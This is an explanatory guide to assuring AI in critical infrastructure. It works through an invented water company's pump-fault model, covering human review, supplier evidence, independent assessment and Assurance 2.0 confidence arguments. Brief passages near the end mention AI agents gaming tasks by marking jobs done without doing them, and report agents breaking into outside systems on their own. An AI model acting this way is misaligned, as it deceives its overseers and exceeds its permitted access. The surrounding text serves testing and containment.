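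The evidence for over-reliance is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. The studies of experts doing their own kind of work found a much weaker effect or none. Control-room staff are also experts doing their own work, so the studies of online workers probably exaggerate how much they would over-rely on AI. But the radiologists were experts too, and they followed a lot of bad advice. People can also rely on AI too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants with AI advice were right 64% of the time on a task where the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

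Loss of skill, which CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about, is harder to study. These experiments can't measure a decline that takes years, because each participant spent a few hours in them at most. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which fluent AI help made people feel they understood a subject while they learned the least. To find out whether its staff are losing skills, the water company could have inspectors diagnose some pumps without the model every few months and compare their scores over time.

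### Whether explanations and confidence ratings help

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested both remedies. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed more about how the system had reached its advice. About half of the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

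Among students without confidence ratings, the fuller display raised the share of good advice they accepted from 85% to 91%, but the share of bad advice they rejected rose only from 72% to 73%. The explanations therefore gave almost no protection against bad advice, even though a careful reader could have found the errors in the display. The nursing study also found that explanations had very little influence.

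The confidence ratings were perfectly calibrated. The researchers told the students that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and in each block of 100 missions the advice was right in 45 of the 50 cases marked "highly" and 30 of the 50 marked "somewhat". The students used the ratings, rejecting 74% of the bad advice marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of the bad advice marked "highly confident". But overall, their decisions were no better than those of students who saw no ratings. Calibration is still worth having, because an uncalibrated rating could mislead people badly, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions.

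Earlier work on confidence displays gave mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which a changing display of the system's confidence made them less likely to follow bad advice. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice. The pump company's crews could make the same mistake with the alarms marked 10%.

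Other designs look more promising. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, and having people decide before they see the advice also helps. For the pumps, the software could show an engineer the stretch of recording that triggered the alarm next to a healthy one from the same pump. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that the way GridOptions, the Dutch grid tool, presents its options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is plausible, but the tool's trial didn't test the claim with poor advice.

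### When human review counts as a safeguard

There is a good case for human review. People have information that a model lacks, such as the sound of a pump or the news that a contractor is working on its power supply. The nursing researchers found that neither the nurses nor the AI did better in every case, so each could in principle correct the other. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that people and software together can do better than either alone. Their 142 students chose the right vehicle 85% of the time alone and 89% of the time with recommendations that were right in 82.5% of cases. With recommendations, the students were right slightly less often about whether the system's information was accurate (93% of the time, compared with 94% without).

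Critics object that a person's presence proves very little. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that someone may remain responsible for a decision while the system shapes their attention and confidence, and therefore their judgment. Warnings may not solve this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's provision on automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) a vague recognition of human fallibility. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

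The critics are right that nobody should assume human review works as a safeguard. A reviewer helps only when the model is wrong, and people may do unusually badly in those cases. The very experienced radiologists misread 18% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 54% when it was wrong. Using the first figure to calculate how often the person and the model would both be wrong would give only a third of the true rate.

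The water company's decision could depend on how many of the model's missed faults reviewers catch. With a temperature cut-out that fails on 10% of the model's misses, the company would have 0.4 serious outages a year, above its limit of 0.25. If reviewers caught half of the misses, and the cut-out did no worse on the rest, outages would fall to 0.2 a year. Under the same assumption about the cut-out, reviewers would have to catch at least 37.5% of the misses for the company to meet its limit.

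An engineer who only responds to alarms would catch none of the faults the model misses, so the review has to include pumps that the model rates as healthy. Someone might check each station's readings once a day before seeing the model's prediction, or visit the pumps in rotation. A visit is better where possible, since a person relying on the same electrical recording as the model may miss the same cracked shaft.

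The company then has to measure how many misses the reviewers catch. Only four real misses happen a year, which is too few, so engineers would have to plant some. They could take recordings of past faults that the model missed, including faults from other companies, and mix them unlabelled into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers caught at least 21 out of 40, the company could be 95% confident that they catch more than 37.5%. Researchers at Ohio State University similarly recommend testing people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor AI output.

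The test should match the conditions reviewers work in. Some of the planted faults should come during a busy night shift or a storm, and reviewers should have no more time for them than they would in service. The company also needs evidence that reviewers have the authority to send a crew against the model's advice, and that the crew can arrive before the pump fails. It should repeat the test after a year or so, when reviewers have got used to a model that is nearly always right. Until it has a result, it should estimate its serious outages as if nobody reviewed the model's predictions.

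## Getting evidence from suppliers and independent assessors

Nearly everything the invented water company knows about its pump model comes from the supplier, including the figures of 600 test faults and 12 misses. This is normal because, as techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* points out, most infrastructure organisations buy AI instead of building it, so the evidence usually belongs to someone else.

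Buyers have the most influence just before they sign a contract, but many make little use of it. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) describes a workshop held by techUK, which represents British technology companies. It reports that buyers rarely request model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model and its test results, largely because most buyers can't interpret them. Suppliers mostly disclose too little, and buyers lack the knowledge or bargaining power to get more. A half-day workshop can't show how common these problems are, but suppliers also took part and had little reason to exaggerate them.

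### What to ask for

The water company should put its requests in the invitation to bid, while suppliers are still competing.

| Request | Why it matters for the pump model |
|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | The supplier may never have meant the model for submerged pumps |
| Exact version and settings | The test results apply only to these |
| Origins of the training data | They show which makes and conditions the model has learned from |
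| Test cases, including any left out | Leaving out difficult cases lowers the reported miss rate |
| Known failures | The company can keep inspecting for those faults |
| Security testing | Someone who tampered with the sensor data could hide a fault |
| Update policy | The company needs time to retest a new version, and the right to refuse it |
| Access for assessors | Without access, nobody outside can check the other answers |
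| Notice of incidents | A fault missed at another customer's site may be missed here next |

Excluding faults from a test can change the decision. Suppose the supplier had started with 660 faults and dropped 60 because the recordings were noisy, as some recordings from the company's own stations will be. It could report 12 misses in 600, a miss rate of 2%. But if the model would have missed half of the noisy ones, its miss rate on all 660 would be 6.4%, and the company would lose money by buying it.

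A supplier that lists no known failures is either hiding them or hasn't examined its own results, since its test found 12.

The contract has to cover incident reporting because the law may not. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the UK government is looking at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans put no obligation on AI developers and that any reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services. Where the EU's AI Act applies, suppliers must report serious incidents to the authorities, but this may not help other customers in time.

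Existing contracts need checking as well. According to techUK, suppliers regularly switch on AI features in products that customers already have, sometimes without telling them. A clause requiring the customer's written consent for any new AI feature would prevent this.

### The system card and its contract terms

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, designed a form called a system card for collecting this kind of evidence. The card covers the whole system and its intended use, and once complete it serves as the assurance case. They wrote it for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, after interviewing 28 people and holding a workshop with industry.

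The card opens with a short summary for senior staff, which can mark areas of concern in red or amber. The buyer then describes what the system is for, which uses are prohibited, the legal basis, and any non-AI options it considered. The supply chain section names the organisation responsible for each stage of development, with a contact at each, and records where the data, models and hardware came from. The performance and security section includes results at different thresholds and on unfamiliar inputs, and the remaining security risks. The card ends with ethical questions and a plan for monitoring, updates and reviews.

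Much of this would suit a water company. Different people fill in and assess the card, and whoever reports a result must explain why they chose that measure. Powell and Oswald also expect most buyers to run their own performance tests, because a supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use.

However, the card sets no pass mark, so a complete card could describe a model that misses far too many faults. Each buyer has to decide how much risk it will accept, and the water company would need to add its own limits from the statement it wrote at the start. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a short case study of the framework, adds that the approach takes a lot of expertise and staff time and depends on suppliers who may not want to share what they know.

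To deal with that reluctance, Powell and Oswald suggest contract terms that let the buyer or an independent party carry out audits and spot-checks, and that require the supplier to document where its data came from. The supplier would also have to report and fix faults, and keep a dated copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred. If the pump supplier retrained its model the week after an overflow and kept no copy, investigators might never find out why the old version missed the fault.

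A buyer can base these terms on published standard clauses. The City of Amsterdam has a set, and the European Commission has versions for high-risk and other AI systems. A British company would still need a lawyer to adapt them.

Powell and Oswald also mention terms that limit how far a supplier can use the customer's data to improve its product. These could give a small operator some bargaining power. If the pump supplier has few recordings of the old make of pump, the water company could offer its own recordings in return for access to the test results.

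### What has happened since 2024

For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 officials and industry representatives about current practice. Some national security bodies now use model cards, standard questions and ethics panels. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has made Bailo, its software for managing model cards, publicly available. Each card in Bailo gets a technical review and a policy review.

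This resembles what Powell and Oswald proposed, but GCHQ was already using Bailo when they wrote, so their report can't have prompted it. Karner and colleagues don't report how many organisations have adopted the full system card, or whether it has led anyone to reject a bad system.

They found much less progress elsewhere. Interviewees described AI assurance in defence as "nascent", and many police organisations are at an early stage. Some buyers assume that any product on sale has already been through assurance. One interviewee wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, contractors to show that they meet them, and the government to check the result. That division of work would also suit a water company, which knows its own limits but may not know how to test a model.

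### What each kind of assessment establishes

Karner and colleagues found that "assurance" means different things to different people. Before relying on an outside assessment, the company has to find out what the assessor examined.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certification | How the supplier organises its AI work | The supplier has suitable procedures and follows them | How often a particular product fails |
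| Product testing | One version's outputs on a set of cases | A failure rate for similar cases | How the product will do in other conditions |
| Audit | Records of data, tests and changes | Whether the supplier did what it says it did | Whether that was enough for this use |
| Assessment with access to internals | Training data, code and the model itself | Whether the tests were fair, and how retraining changes the answers | Rare failures and hazards at the site |

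ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on an organisation's practices and that the certified organisation can be a single department. A supplier could therefore hold a certificate that doesn't cover the team that built the pump model. The consortium adds that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep performance consistent when a supplier retrains a model.

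NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the international rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. A supplier can withhold confidential material, such as source code and raw data, if the certifier decides it can still do an adequate audit. A buyer shown a certificate should ask which teams it covers and what the auditors didn't see.

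UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November that BSI was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for this standard. Earlier that autumn, UKAS had listed six others that were nearly ready and said that 12 more were applying. UKAS checks BSI, and BSI checks how the supplier manages its work, but neither check requires running the pump model on any recordings. The certificate is still useful because a supplier with orderly records can answer questions faster.

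Product testing comes closest to what the water company needs. British police had the National Physical Laboratory arrange independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition. Similarly, the company could have a laboratory run the pump model on recordings the supplier has never seen.

Access to internals helps most with checking what surrounds the model, such as the data used to train and test it, since nobody can yet read a trained model's numbers the way an engineer reads a program. An outside tester can't tell whether the supplier trained the model on the same pumps it used in the test, but an assessor with lists of the training and test pumps could find out in an afternoon. Suleiman and colleagues showed in their pipeline study how much this kind of overlap can inflate a score.

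### Who pays the assessor

A supplier pays for its own certification, so a certifier that often refuses certificates may lose customers to one that doesn't. The rules reproduced by NABCB reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it, because certifiers' income still comes from the companies they certify. Under the rules, certifiers have to show that financial pressure doesn't affect their decisions, and they can't sell AI consultancy or internal audits to those companies.

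The conflict can be worse in product testing, because a supplier can commission several tests and show buyers only the best. Suppose the pump model really missed 6% of faults, and five honest assessors each tested it on 50 faults. Each assessor would have a 19% chance of finding at most one miss, which the supplier could advertise as a miss rate of 2% or less. The chance that at least one of the five would get such a result is 65%. The company can guard against this by requiring the supplier to disclose every assessment of the model, including any that it stopped early.

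It would be better for the operator to choose and pay the assessor. This doesn't remove all the pressure on the assessor, since a manager who has already announced the project may also want a good result. The assessor should report directly to the board, and its fee shouldn't depend on what it finds.

Independent testing may be too expensive for a small company. techUK argues that reusable assurance evidence would reduce costs for buyers and suppliers. Several water companies could share one assessment of the supplier's data, security and update process, because these are the same for every customer. Each company would still need its own miss rate, because each has a different mix of pumps.

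### Why suppliers withhold information

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives several reasons companies don't share information with assessors. They may want to protect commercial secrets such as training data, or fear that sharing too much will make their systems less secure. Some put sales first, don't understand the risks their systems pose, or have never recorded the information properly. Powell and Oswald add that concerns about copyright make suppliers less open about their data.

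Some of these reasons are good. A detailed list of the faults the pump model misses would help the crews, but also a saboteur. The supplier could give the list to a few named engineers and keep it out of the general documentation.

Other material can go to an assessor without reaching the customer. Powell and Oswald suggest escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the supplier's confidential material. An assessor could also use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment for examining a system without taking its contents away. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted enclaves for AI testing with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private access to data.

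A supplier that won't show its training data could instead give a warranty, for example that it used none of the test recordings in training. If the warranty proved false, the company could claim compensation, which would help pay for repairs but wouldn't prevent an overflow.

The water company can also test the model without learning the supplier's secrets. If it already records the current in its motors, it could collect recordings of 200 past faults and run the model on them. If the model missed four, the company could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below about 4.5%, which is less than the 6% at which it breaks even. The company should not share the recordings with the supplier, because if the supplier trained the next version on them, they would be useless for testing it.

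If a supplier refuses every compromise, the company can follow the same rule as certifiers, who can't carry out an audit until they have the access they need. It could still buy the model for a smaller role and keep the inspectors working as before.

### The assurance market in the UK

The roadmap reports that the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, has more than 524 companies, but that the quality of their work is unclear. It also cites research suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could do harm.

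The government considered certifying assessment methods and accrediting assessment firms, but judged the market too immature for either to work well yet. It decided to start by developing a profession, with qualifications for individual assessors. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products, although a product certificate would be more useful to a water company than an assessor's qualifications.

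Progress has been slow. The government set up a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and a map of the information they need from clients. techUK's *One year on*, written for a meeting in September 2026, describes all three as under way. The government had also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods that would open for applications in spring 2026. techUK still planned to discuss at the September meeting what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

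Two assessors can both report "accuracy" and mean different things. The Centre for AI Measurement, run by NPL, could make their assessments easier to compare. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an event notice for 10 November 2026, says the centre will work on defining what a test measures, quantifying its uncertainty, and producing reliable evidence of how systems perform in practice. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists the contract at £10.5 million before tax, running from April 2026 to March 2030, so a company buying a pump model now will have to decide before the work is finished.

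techUK published its paper on critical infrastructure around the start of December 2026. It recommends that each operator establish who is responsible for AI risk from start to finish, and that one-off assessments give way to continuous monitoring. It asks the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI, develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards, and add AI to existing systems for reporting incidents. It would leave AI in infrastructure to the existing sector regulators, who would publish shared expectations.

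The recommendations are sensible, and the map would fill the gap in knowledge that RAND Europe found. But the recommendations come from discussions and interviews, so they show what people in the industry want but not whether it would work. techUK's members include companies that sell AI and assurance, which stand to gain if operators buy more of both.

### General-purpose models and agents

A supplier of pump software may build it on another company's general-purpose language model, and may know little about that model. The water company's contract should require the supplier to pass on any notice it receives of changes or incidents. The contract should also name a dated version of the model and require the supplier to keep that version available long enough for the water company to test its replacement.

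Published test scores are hard to interpret when a model's training data is unknown. If the training data included a benchmark's questions and answers, a high score may partly reflect memorisation. The water company can avoid this problem by writing test questions from its own maintenance records and never publishing them.

Even if a model hasn't memorized a benchmark's answers, its score isn't a failure rate for a plant. Suppose a benchmark measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. That rate excludes the questions a model gets right, so a model with a much lower guessing rate can still give more wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives wrong answers to 6.6%. The benchmark's questions also probably differ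 from those that control room staff would ask.

A test of how often agents cheat, for example by marking a job as done without doing it, would have a similar limit, because the result would depend on which tasks the testers chose. An agent that handles work orders at a water company might have an opportunity to cheat every day or hardly ever, and the harm would depend on what the agent could control. Repeating the same test wouldn't show how often the agent would have that opportunity or how much harm it could do.

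An operator can still use published results to choose which products to test and what to test for. If the water company wanted a language model to draft maintenance reports, it could give the model 100 different sets of records, each with a reading missing. If the model never made up the missing reading, and the records were typical of the company's own, the company could be 95% confident that the model would make up a reading in less than 3% of cases where one was missing.

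The company also has to check that the test computer is isolated from the plant. ITPro reports a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems by themselves, including breaches by four versions of Anthropic's Claude. If someone at the water company left a test computer connected to the plant, an agent under test might reach working pumps. Before the test starts, an engineer who didn't set it up should try to reach the pumps from the test computer and confirm that it can't be done.

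## Summarising the evidence for the person who decides

By now the invented water company could have hundreds of pages of test results, audit reports, contract terms and engineers' notes, and its board may have half an hour to consider them. Somebody has to work out which documents matter to the decision and why, usually by building an assurance case. The board can read a summary instead of the whole case, but the summary should be based on the case.

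### A small assurance case for the pumps

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model misses no more than 3.2% of faults". Evidence is what people have measured or observed. The argument is the set of reasons why the evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and why those claims together support the top-level claim.

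For the water company, the top claim is that serious outages will stay within the board's limit of 0.25 a year if the model replaces routine inspections. Five claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps develop no more than 200 faults a year | Repair and breakdown records | The pumps are getting older |
| The model misses no more than 3.2% of them | The supplier's test, with 12 misses in 600 | The test used other companies' pumps |
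| The temperature cut-out fails on no more than 3.9% of those misses | Past breakdowns, and a check for shared sensors and cables | There are very few misses to learn from |
| A crew acts on every true alarm in time | Call-out records and drills | Staff may ignore alarms or be busy in a storm |
| Nothing important changes before the next review | Contract terms on updates, and regular retests | The pumps or their surroundings may change unnoticed |

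If the first three claims are true, missed faults cause at most 0.25 serious outages a year (200 × 3.2% × 3.9%). The case also depends on the last two claims, because crews have to act on the alarms and the test results have to stay valid. A full case would have a similar branch for cost.

Setting out the claims like this shows where the case is weak. Engineers would have to see the cut-out work on 76 consecutive model misses to be 95% confident in the claim about it from experience alone. At four misses a year, that would take 19 years. More tests of the model wouldn't help, so the engineers have to rely mainly on finding and separating whatever the model and the cut-out share.

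### The steps in an Assurance 2.0 argument

Many assurance cases allow any kind of reasoning between claims, which makes them hard to check. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter method that builds every argument from five kinds of step.

| Step | What it does | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe enough" becomes "no more than 0.25 serious outages a year" |
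| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | One claim for each make of pump |
| Calculation | Works out a figure from other claims | Faults × miss rate × cut-out failure rate |
| Substitution | Supports one claim with a different one | "It missed 12 of 600 test faults" supports "it will miss no more than 3.2% of ours" |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a document to a claim about what somebody measured | The signed test report supports "it missed 12 of 600 test faults" |

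The method separates what somebody measured from what the company wants to know, because people easily confuse the two. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, but nobody could count the holes in planes that had crashed. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the places with few holes rather than those with many, since planes hit there tended not to return. A supplier's test set has the same kind of gap, because it leaves out the faults that nobody found.

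Most steps also have a side-claim, which states the condition that makes the step valid. The substitution in the table needs the side-claim that the company's faults resemble those in the test. A decomposition by make of pump needs the side-claim that the list includes every make. Writing these conditions down gives critics specific claims to challenge.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower claims and the side-claim are. They argue that if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the upper one, the reasoning is wrong or a claim is missing. People still have to judge whether the claims are true. The standard for the whole case is that no credible new information would change the decision.

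That is hard to do in a case for a learned model. The method is mainly for conventional systems, which their engineers understand almost completely. Nobody understands the pump model that well, so its case has to rely more on tests and the cut-out.

### How far the evidence favours a claim

Evidence can be consistent with a claim and still provide hardly any support for it. To measure the support, an assessor can ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

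weight of evidence = log (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the claim is that the pump model misses fewer than 6% of faults, the company's break-even rate. To keep the calculation simple, the table compares a model that misses 2% with one that misses 6%. The chances in the first row are guesses, and the rest follow from the miss rates.

| Evidence | Chance if the model misses 2% | Chance if it misses 6% | Ratio |
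|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has a certificate for its management system | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| The model catches all five faults in a six-month trial at two stations | 90% | 73% | 1.2 |
| The model misses at most four of 200 past faults at the company's own stations | 63% | 0.6% | About 99 |

The test on the company's own recordings is far more valuable than the certificate or the trial, though those would look good in a presentation. A poor model could easily have the certificate and the trial, but it would almost certainly fail the test.

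The same reasoning helps in choosing what evidence to collect next. Once a model has passed several similar tests, nobody would be surprised if it passed another. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, which usually means a different kind of evidence. After a good test on recordings, the company might learn more by opening up 20 pumps that the model rates as healthy.

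### Recording doubts as defeaters

A defeater may contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence for it, or undermine the inference from the evidence to the claim. An engineer could object to the claimed miss rate because the model does badly on an old make of pump, because several of the 600 recordings came from the same fault, or because other companies' pumps handle cleaner water.

Somebody then investigates the objection. If it is right, the company has to change the case or the system. If it is wrong, the company records why in the case, so that nobody repeats the work. The company can also openly accept a minor doubt as a remaining risk. Until it does one of these things, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported under Assurance 2.0. One open question about the old make of pump would therefore leave the top claim unsupported, however good the other evidence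 was.

Some engineers measure progress by counting the defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A case with nine trivial defeaters resolved and a serious one still open would score nine out of ten.

### How doubts add up

Suppose the water company's engineers are 95% confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If the engineers don't know whether the claims are independent, they can add the doubts instead. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so they can be at least 75% confident that all five claims are true, however the claims are related. To be 95% confident that all five are true, they would need to be about 99% confident in each.

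The top claim could be true even if one of the five were false. If the model missed 5% of faults but the cut-out failed on only 1% of those, serious outages would still be well within the limit. The 77% is therefore a cautious figure for the top claim.

The calculation is more useful for finding weak points. If the engineers are 70% confident in the claim about the cut-out and 95% confident in each of the other four, their overall confidence is 57%. Raising one of the stronger claims to 99% would increase that to 59%, while raising the claim about the cut-out to 95% would increase it to 77%, so the next month of work should go into the cut-out.

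Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts in every case. Both methods make a thorough case look worse than a sketchy one, because each extra claim lowers the overall confidence. Neither method reflects why an argument has several claims. Multiplication still suits a chain in which every link has to work, like the one from a developing fault to a repaired pump. Bloomfield and Rushby propose different calculations for other arguments.

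When two checks support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts that each leaves. If engineers are 95% confident in a claim from testing and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the software, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. This assumes that the checks are independent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the assessor is only 90% confident of that, so the combined confidence falls to 99.5% × 90%, or about 90%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though a second favourable check shouldn't reduce confidence in the claim. Their more cautious rule for overlapping checks takes the higher of the two figures, which gives a more sensible 95%.

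When claims cover separate parts of a problem, the overall confidence is an average weighted by each part's share of the risk. If the company were 95% confident in the model for newer pumps, which account for three-quarters of the risk, and 50% confident for the old make, the average would be 84%. A board that saw only the average wouldn't know that confidence for the old make was just 50%.

### Applying the method to a frontier AI system

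In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on a safety case for the claim that a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, would not create an unacceptable risk of cyber attacks. They examined only a small part of the case, the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five, and take the model offline within one more.

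Counting side-claims, this fragment had seven elements, to which the researchers gave illustrative confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17% confidence in the fragment, and adding up the doubts instead gave zero. To reach 95%, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each element, and a complete case would have many more elements.

The researchers could do the arithmetic and assign a probability of 1 to a claim that merely restated a test result, but they had much more trouble with predictions about people and events. Nobody can say with 99.3% confidence that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day, or that monitoring would detect a kind of attack nobody has yet imagined. A water company would find it just as hard to put a probability on the claim that crews will act on every alarm in time.

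To get such estimates, the researchers prompted 50 copies of a small OpenAI model to answer as various kinds of expert and to revise their forecasts over several rounds. On 100 past questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. The researchers then used it to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to be right. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and the results varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise. The researchers count this consistency as an advantage, but agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that the estimates are correct. A panel like this might help a company think of doubts, but people should decide whether those doubts are right.

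The numbers were still useful for setting priorities. In the example, resolving a doubt about how quickly the developer would detect attacks raised overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about the shutdown raised it to only 20%. The researchers also found that making estimates can improve a case even when nobody should trust the total.

### Criticism of numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway's review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), covered twelve methods. The people who proposed the methods had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway varied such examples and got implausible answers from nine of the methods. With one method, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%,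 but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway also showed that how an assessor divides a claim can change the answer. The plain average of one claim at 95% and another at 50% is 72.5%. If the assessor replaces the stronger claim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. They concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

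Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method calculates confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. Nobody would accept an argument that depended on a claim with 0.01% confidence, so the calculation would never take place. They call the example with ten claims contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. A simpler answer is that the average stays at 72.5% if the ten claims share the weight of the one they replaced.

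These replies deal with the counterexamples but don't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby hope their method will prove valuable in practice, but most practitioners will need persuading. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, in which 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one a positive view.

Words can be ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. But they also recall the Challenger disaster, where managers trusted numerical risk estimates over engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. Calculated confidence makes sense as a way to compare arguments and find their weak points, but not as a pass mark. The summary for the board should also distinguish counted figures, such as 12 misses in 600, from those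 based on opinion.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. They may look for supporting evidence, interpret doubtful results favourably and stop once the document looks complete, so an unsafe system can have an impressive case.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser also failed to do its job properly.

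A water company could make the same mistake after two good years with its pump model. The Nimrod case also shows that hiring an independent reviewer isn't enough. The reviewer has to look for reasons the claim might be false, and somebody has to act on what the reviewer finds.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, proposes counter-cases for this purpose. A challenger at the water company would try to prove that ending inspections will cause more than 0.25 serious outages a year. They might argue that a flooded cabinet would disable the model and the cut-out together, or that neither would catch a cracked shaft. If the engineers can't refute the counter-case, the company shouldn't rely on the original case. Bloomfield and Rushby now include refuting a claim's denial as a sixth kind of step.

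Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge, first by the team itself, then by colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where lawyers on each side argue as strongly as they can and their biases largely cancel out. The comparison holds only if the challengers have enough time, access and skill. A consultant with two days and no access to the test data is poorly placed to challenge a team that has worked on the case for a year.

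The evidence that challenge works is encouraging but thin. Barrett and colleagues cite a practitioner's report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't strongly biased towards believing the system was safe. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a report of engineers successfully arguing from counter-claims on real systems, but say that using defeaters systematically is new and needs further evaluation. These successes don't show how often challengers miss a serious flaw. The water company could get some idea by planting a few errors in a copy of its case, such as a miss rate from the wrong version of the model, and counting how many the challengers find.

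### The sentencing statement

After reviewing a case, an assessor can write what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, a short signed judgment for the person who decides. Barrett and colleagues give a template in which the assessor states whether the system satisfies the top claim and confirms that they understand the system, the decision and how much depends on it. The assessor also explains how the evidence leads to the claim, which doubts they explored, what evidence could prove them wrong and how they dealt with their own biases.

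The statement makes a particular person answerable for the judgment, which a 200-page case with a dozen contributors may not do. It could also become a form that people sign without thinking. The best protection against this is to ask what evidence could prove the assessor wrong, because the answer has to be specific to the system.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend a simple chart with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far independent experts agree, and numerical confidence. This fits the argument in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence. Numerical confidence is low in Barrett and colleagues' example chart, and they expect this to prompt questions from the decision-maker, as it should.

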